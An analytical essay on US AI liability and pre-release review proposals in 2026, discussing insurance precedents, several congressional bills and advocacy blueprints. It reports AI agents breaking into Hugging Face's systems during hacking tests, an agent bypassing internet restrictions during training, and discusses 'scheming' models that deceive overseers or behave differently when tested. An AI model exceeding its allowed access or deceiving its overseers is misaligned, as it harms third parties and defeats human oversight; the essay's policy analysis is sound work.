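Insurance has the most practical experience behind it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Each large reactor site now carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider how to pay the remaining victims.

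The Price-Anderson Act has worked for moderate accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. For a serious accident, nuclear operators must give up many of the usual legal defenses, including the argument that they were not at fault. Because every operator might have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

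*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues for a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to insure against such losses. Trout expects insurers to study the risk, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as he finds they did in the nuclear industry. He does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

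The precedent's weak point is its limit on liability. A $16 billion pool would cover 1.6 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. In the illustration, a developer with $200 billion of coverage would pay a premium of at least $2 billion a year, bringing its share of the $10 billion expected loss to $3 billion. To face the whole loss, it would need $900 billion of coverage. American property and casualty insurers had about $1 trillion of capital in total in 2024, and they would not risk nearly all of it on one customer.

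Premiums also deter carelessness only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Nuclear engineers can use past records to estimate the chance that a pump will fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. An insurer might therefore charge every developer a similar price, and the insurance would compensate some victims without rewarding careful developers. Federal licensing also protected the public from nuclear accidents, because companies needed a license to build or operate a commercial reactor from the industry's start.

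### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, which makes the incident similar to the freight company's case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

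Hugging Face presumably paid for its own investigation and repairs unless OpenAI compensated it privately, and neither company seems to have published the cost. As of December 2026, Hugging Face does not seem to have sued. It may have had no large loss to recover, or it may not have wanted OpenAI's lawyers to examine its security.

In a lawsuit, the court would have had few precedents for deciding who owes damages or how careful a developer must be. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts thought existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it was unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

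OpenAI made large changes anyway. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Delays like these cost money, and OpenAI accepted them even though no damages award is known.

OpenAI blamed the break-in on "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to Dickinson Wright, and called it the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models. Other pressures, including bad publicity and the prospect of new laws, probably contributed to its change of course. Its lawyers may also have worried about future claims, so the case doesn't prove that liability had no effect. It does show that a developer can change course after a near miss without first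 losing a lawsuit.

The changes were not enough. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and that the company said it would pause all other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. A company that had just lost a large lawsuit might have acted more cautiously in August, but nobody can know.

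The break-in is close to an ideal test case for Weil's proposal. The damage was apparently limited, but the same kind of failure could be far worse if the agents reached a hospital or a power grid. Under existing law, OpenAI would probably owe at most the cost of the repairs. The incident may still increase legal risk for OpenAI and its competitors, because no developer can now plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee agents attacking real companies during a test.

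### Trump's task force

After the summer's incidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reported, and the president said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences.

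This is a strange position for opponents of new legislation to take, because if existing law is as uncertain as the experts Eastland quotes believe, developers have little reason to fear it until courts or Congress clarify it. A duty to report incidents would help meet Shavell's third condition, because victims would learn whom to sue. But a task force statement doesn't create such a duty.

Senator Hawley, who chaired the hearing at which Painter testified, wanted Congress to write new liability rules. He compared the July break-in to failures that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries, according to Krishnan. He predicted that companies would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training" if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did, MeriTalk reported. Painter, who studies AI systems professionally, asked mainly for more public information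 about what they can do, how well their safeguards work and when they misbehave.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies that build or run AI agents.

The bill would require developers to put reasonable safeguards on agents they know, or have reason to know, can hack. As MeriTalk describes it, this duty does not depend on a sale, so it would close much of the gap the AI LEAD Act leaves for testing. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly have denied knowing they could hack. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards had been reasonable.

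The bill would also make operators, the people or companies that run an agent, liable if they knowingly ran one that "recklessly" caused hacking damage. It is unclear whose recklessness this means. Courts don't recognize an agent as having a state of mind, so a judge would probably look for recklessness in the operator. In an op-ed before the bill came out, Hawley wrote that companies would pay for designing agents recklessly and users would pay for deploying them recklessly. "Reason to know" is easier for a claimant to prove than recklessness and is closer to negligence.

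The rule on operators matters to ordinary businesses because of their contracts with AI providers. One major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. A small company could face a hacking claim under the bill and have no right to recover the money from the provider. Large damages are also less likely to deter a small company, which can go bankrupt instead of paying.

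The criminal penalties are the bill's most important addition for catastrophic risk. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Bankruptcy protects shareholders from debts they can't pay, but an executive could still go to prison. In Shavell's terms, this gives the people who make the decisions something to lose that doesn't depend on the company's wealth. Prosecutors would still have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, which is difficult when an AI agent did something nobody at the company asked for.

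The bill would also let the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to stop a developer or operator that attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offense. They could therefore sue before any damage occurred, which the AI LEAD Act doesn't clearly allow. But a company that accidentally lost control of its agent probably hasn't attempted a hacking offense, since an attempt normally requires intent.

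The bill wouldn't apply to the poisoning, because the attacker didn't hack anything. It could apply if a terrorist used an agent to shut down a city's water treatment plant. Published descriptions don't make clear whether Hugging Face could have sued for its own losses or would have had to depend on government lawyers.

It is slightly unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Graham wrote that the senators had introduced it, but according to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, they had "announced" it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright described it as a proposal that Congress had yet to pass, and it does not seem to have advanced by December. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027. Both sponsors will still be senators, though Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Republicans go into the minority.

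### The CLAIM Act

In her news release, Representative Trahan presents the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their AI agents cause.

As Wu described it, the draft would help third parties like Hugging Face and the freight company. A company that buys an AI agent can, at least in theory, negotiate a contract with the developer, but a bystander whose systems the agent damages has no contract and must rely on tort law. If the CLAIM Act let companies sue as well as individuals, it would give companies a claim that the AI LEAD Act seems to deny them. It could also cover harms other than hacking, such as an agent draining a stranger's bank account by fraud.

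But a right to sue would not by itself make a developer able to pay. The published descriptions of the CLAIM Act mention neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for near misses. Omitting them would hardly matter for a $30 million accident, because any large developer could afford the judgment, but for a $1 trillion disaster the bill would have the same weakness as the AI LEAD Act.

As of December 2026, Trahan does not seem to have introduced her discussion draft, so she could still revise it before putting it to the next Congress.

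### Standards for agents

Other members of Congress responded to the break-in with bills that would not change who could sue. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for AI agents, partly so that companies could identify the agents on their networks. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

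These proposals could make lawsuits work better. If agents had carried reliable identification, the operators of RubyGems might have known much sooner whom to blame. A jury could also treat a developer's failure to follow the standards as evidence of carelessness. But under the AI LEAD Act, a product would be automatically defective only if it violated a safety statute or regulation, so failing to follow a voluntary standard would not be enough.

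## Whether liability can replace prior review

Voluntary standards for AI agents would help a jury judge a developer after an accident, but they wouldn't require anyone to check an agent before its release. Some people in the debate over these bills think liability makes prior review (any official check before release) unnecessary. Others give review priority, and some want to combine the two.

### The arguments for each approach

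Dean Ball, who chose tort law over licensing in his draft statute, comes close to wanting liability instead of prior review. So do Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

The best argument for replacing prior review with liability is that courts can adjust the law one case at a time. A judge who rules on a companion chatbot doesn't have to write rules for agents that nobody has built yet. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, as flexible enough for new situations. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so he wasn't relying on judges alone.

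Courts are also harder for an industry to capture. A licensing agency would deal with the same few companies for years, depend on their technical knowledge and recruit from their staff, while a jury hears only one case. But companies can influence which cases courts decide. For example, Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia before any appeals court could rule on whether its app was a product.

People who fear that AI could end humanity tend to put review first, because no one could sue after an extinction. Few of them want review to replace lawsuits. The early version of California's SB 813 came closer to doing that, since it would have given legal protection to models that private organizations had certified. Review also has a weakness that liability lacks, because the reviewer must judge a system before it is widely used, and the system may behave differently during a test.

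If liability and prior review work together, reviewers decide what a careful developer should do before release, and courts make developers that didn't do it pay damages. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about AI companies' safety measures and tests makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. They propose safety documentation that draws on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care.

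Suppose a reviewer finds that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 3 of every 100 attempts and recommends a filter, but the developer leaves it out. After an attack, the victims could use the reviewer's report to show that the danger was foreseeable and that a safer design existed. Without the report, they would have to look for the same facts in the company's files, which might not contain them if the company never ran the test.

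But review can also weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when the Food and Drug Administration has approved a high-risk medical device, patients generally can't sue under state law over the approved design. The reason was that Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for devices. A year later, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the agency had approved it. A law on AI review would therefore need to specify whether people could still sue a developer that had passed.

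### The Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley has supported both liability and review. On 29 September 2025, he introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin and S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), with Richard Blumenthal. S. 2938 would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the AI LEAD Act would cover nearly all software.

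Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up a program to test these models. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights, training data and details of how it was built. A developer that didn't comply could not release the model, even as a free download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

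The program would offer classified tests in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would. It would check for loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", the bill's word for a system that deceives the people in charge of it. The developer would receive a report on the risks and the safety measures.

The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

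The program is not a licensing system, because no official would approve models and the tests have no passing grade. A developer could hand over everything, receive an alarming report and release its model the next day. But the bill doesn't limit how long the department could keep asking for materials, and a developer that hadn't answered couldn't release its model. Ball's description of the plan as a "veto point" therefore misstates the text, though officials could end up using the program that way.

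Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, reached a similar conclusion. Although the department would get no power to oversee developers, the post argued that the duty to provide information and the fine would create a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. The post also noted that the bill provides no new funding. An understaffed program might request very little information, and a developer that received no requests could probably release its model without any real review.

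The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published a favorable assessment, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by one member of its Technical Governance Team. The assessment praised the bill for requiring developers to disclose essentially everything about an advanced system before its release, for focusing on the dangers most likely to destroy civilization, and for setting a precedent of making developers bear some cost for safety. It acknowledged that the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence, and it didn't discuss liability.

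The post identified two main gaps. The plan for permanent oversight would not have to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries weren't building superintelligence. And developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or using it internally.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why internal use matters, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, which the bill would not count as a release. The bill covers slightly more than MIRI's criticism suggests. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a large training run, and the department could probably ask it for information then. But the department would first have to learn about the run, and the bill doesn't require the company to report it.

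### Whether breaking one bill proves a defect under the other

The Risk Evaluation Act might count as one of the safety statutes whose violation proves a defect under the AI LEAD Act. Suppose a developer refuses to give the Energy Department its model's weights and releases the model anyway. An agent built on it shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family could argue that the court must treat the model as defective because the developer broke a statute meant to protect critical infrastructure.

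The developer could reply that breaking a duty to provide information is not evidence of whether the model was safe. Courts usually take this view of unlicensed drivers who have accidents, since they may have been driving well. The family would also have to prove proximate cause. Even if the department had tested the model and found the flaw, the developer could legally have released it unchanged, so its refusal may have made no difference.

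If the developer had cooperated, it could tell the jury that it had obeyed the law, but this would be weak evidence that the model was safe, because the law required only cooperation. If the department's report had warned of the flaw, it might be much better evidence for the family. But the tests would be classified, so the family's lawyers might never see the report.

The two bills would fit together better if Congress acted on the department's plan and passed, for example, a binding standard requiring any agent to get a person's approval before changing a hospital's network. An agent that didn't meet the standard would be defective under the AI LEAD Act, and the family would mainly have to prove that the failure caused the death. Hawley's two bills therefore contain most of a combined system, but the safety standards would require another act of Congress.

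### Hawley against rules written with the companies

By September 2026, several AI executives had warned that their technology might threaten humanity's existence and had called for regulation. Hawley distrusted these calls. He said the executives also supported measures that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, let them work together and let them help write the rules, and he told the hearing "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk. He also objected that companies were warning of "the end of the world" while avoiding blame for the harm their products caused. He proposed instead that whoever breaks something should pay for it.

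The companies' proposals give his suspicion some support. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the blueprint, the government would have to test each advanced model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if testing ran past a deadline. The government would also develop its testing methods with the companies it was testing. The blueprint rejected a blanket safe harbor from liability for severe harms, but it offered only one principle on liability and no workable standard.

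Anthropic proposed stricter rules eight days later. Khan compared them to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating by October, however, only a federal judge could halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relied on Politico's reporting. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

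Companies would benefit from these limits, but a judge's approval also protects them from arbitrary officials. Hawley's argument about who drafts the rules leaves open how much power the government should have.

Hawley has supported both liability and mandatory testing as alternatives to self-regulation. In mid-September, he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At the hearing two weeks later, Blumenthal again urged support for the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, and the bill does not seem to have received a vote by December.

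### Review by executive decision

In 2026 the Trump administration began controlling releases without a new statute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, described an executive order that called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test advanced models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

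Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime that rested on powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported that by August the administration was regularly blocking releases on criteria it had not specified. Developers in 2026 were therefore already facing official vetoes without published standards, though supporters of liability often compare it with a burdensome licensing agency. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act would have limited the government's power to block releases this way.

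### Four proposals from 2026

Several proposals in 2026 would have given review a legal basis. They differed in what a reviewer could do and in how much liability and state law they would have left in place.

| Proposal | Review | Liability | State law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June) | Licensed outside auditors would assess developers' safety practices | Seems to leave ordinary tort law in place | Suspends laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years | Discussion draft; its sponsors followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July |
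| Senate negotiators' draft (reported in September) | Government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge it in court | Duty of care; unclear whether victims could sue | Overrides state laws on certain risks | No agreed bill seems to have emerged |
| Senator Cantwell's framework (October) | Independent audit before release, against federal standards | Legal accountability for foreseeable harm, without details | Not addressed | Outline, not a bill |
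| ARI's blueprint (August) | Government sets standards, examines developers and can issue emergency orders | Passing an examination gives no protection from lawsuits | States can set stricter rules | Advocacy proposal, not a bill |

The Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but found that its audits lacked clear enforcement. The center could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Lawsuits could help, because an injured person could show a jury the advice the developer had ignored.

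But Bullock doubted that the threat of lawsuits would keep auditors honest. Under the Illinois audit law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so he expected auditors to compete by making as little trouble as possible. Only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring a lenient one. He preferred the House draft because it would let federal officials write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licenses.

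He nevertheless thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would suspend state laws for three years. The draft exempts "generally applicable" laws, which should protect an ordinary negligence claim, but a state statute aimed specifically at AI developers might not survive. Bullock expected courts to consider a law's practical effect, so a rule that made developers strictly liable for flaws they could fix only in training might count as regulating development. The draft also exempts rules on what happens after deployment, and that exemption would be a state's best defense.

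The FRONTIER Act, the sponsors' later bill, would reserve some duties for the biggest companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), licensed outside bodies would assess whether the safety practices of "very large" developers were adequate. The office describes these developers as having gross revenues above $5 billion and spending at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A company with an equally capable model but revenue of $4 billion would avoid that assessment. In October, Trahan proposed her liability rules separately, in the CLAIM Act. The FRONTIER Act does not seem to have passed the House by December, and it will lapse with the other bills.

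The Senate negotiators' draft would give companies a "duty of care", a term from negligence law, to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. But the published accounts describe officials enforcing the duty and do not mention private lawsuits. Reuters could not determine what precautions would count as "reasonable".

According to Rozen, the draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. If that provision covered tort claims and the duty of care gave victims no right to sue, people injured by such a weapon could lose the only claim they have now. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that preserves state tort law.

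Stan reported that the negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. In September, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. Senators left Washington before the November elections without advancing a broad AI bill, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published the proposal closest to licensing. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, covering dangers such as hacking, weapons and agents that escape from tests.

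Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed the choice of NIST because NIST usually writes voluntary guidance. Opponents of regulation have less reason to welcome it than Cato suggests, since Cantwell called for enforceable standards and would hold back models that didn't meet them. Cato also regretted that the framework did not address differences between state laws.

Cantwell wants legal accountability for foreseeable harms, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. "Foreseeable" suggests negligence more than strict liability, but the published descriptions of her framework leave out who could sue and what they would have to prove. Cantwell led the committee from 2021 to 2025 and could chair it again under a Democratic majority, according to MeriTalk. That would improve the framework's prospects.

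ARI, the advocacy group that had criticized the RISE Act's unaudited model cards, published the most detailed plan for combining review with liability. The plan would cover companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. It would apply to models they used internally as well as those they released. Officials could order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

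The plan also includes safeguards against regulatory capture. At first, government examiners would do all the checking. If private auditors later took on some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could depend too heavily on one client. The government would still make the final decision on whether a company's safety practices were adequate. These safeguards would make capture less likely, though the government would still rely on a few companies for much of its technical knowledge.

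A developer that passed every examination would get no immunity, safe harbor or presumption in its favor. ARI would allow private auditors some protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, but would remove it once the public depended on the auditors' work. In a separate list of conditions for overriding state AI laws, ARI wanted Congress to preserve state claims for damages.

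The AI LEAD Act would work better alongside Cantwell's or ARI's standards than alongside the Risk Evaluation Act, because breaking one of those standards would be some evidence about whether the model was safe.

### What safety groups put first

On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders to set out the minimum they would expect from a federal law on advanced AI. The law would have to include binding safety standards set by the government, require independent auditors to examine models and their development, and leave states free to go further.

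The letter leaves out liability, even from its list of other measures that deserve attention, such as whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots. The groups evidently regarded standards and audits as essential and new liability rules as unnecessary in a first law, though the letter doesn't formally rank them. Encode and Issue One, two of the signatories, had endorsed the AI LEAD Act a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute had published two model liability bills that July.

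The groups explained why they wanted standards and audits, but not why they left out liability. They argued that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their own safety commitments. A lawsuit would reveal some of this, but usually only after someone had been hurt.

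Specialists in testing AI also favored checks before harm occurs. At the hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, recommended mandatory testing by evaluators embedded in companies, while a model is in development and while the company uses it internally. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call. Those records would help an evaluator spot a dangerous agent and could later help a court decide what had gone wrong.

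The groups' priorities depend on officials being willing to use their powers. The House draft would give much of the responsibility to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. An injured person can sue without the secretary's approval. Liability is therefore most useful as a supplement to review when the reviewers are slow, short of money or too close to the industry, as long as the law creating the review preserves the right to sue.
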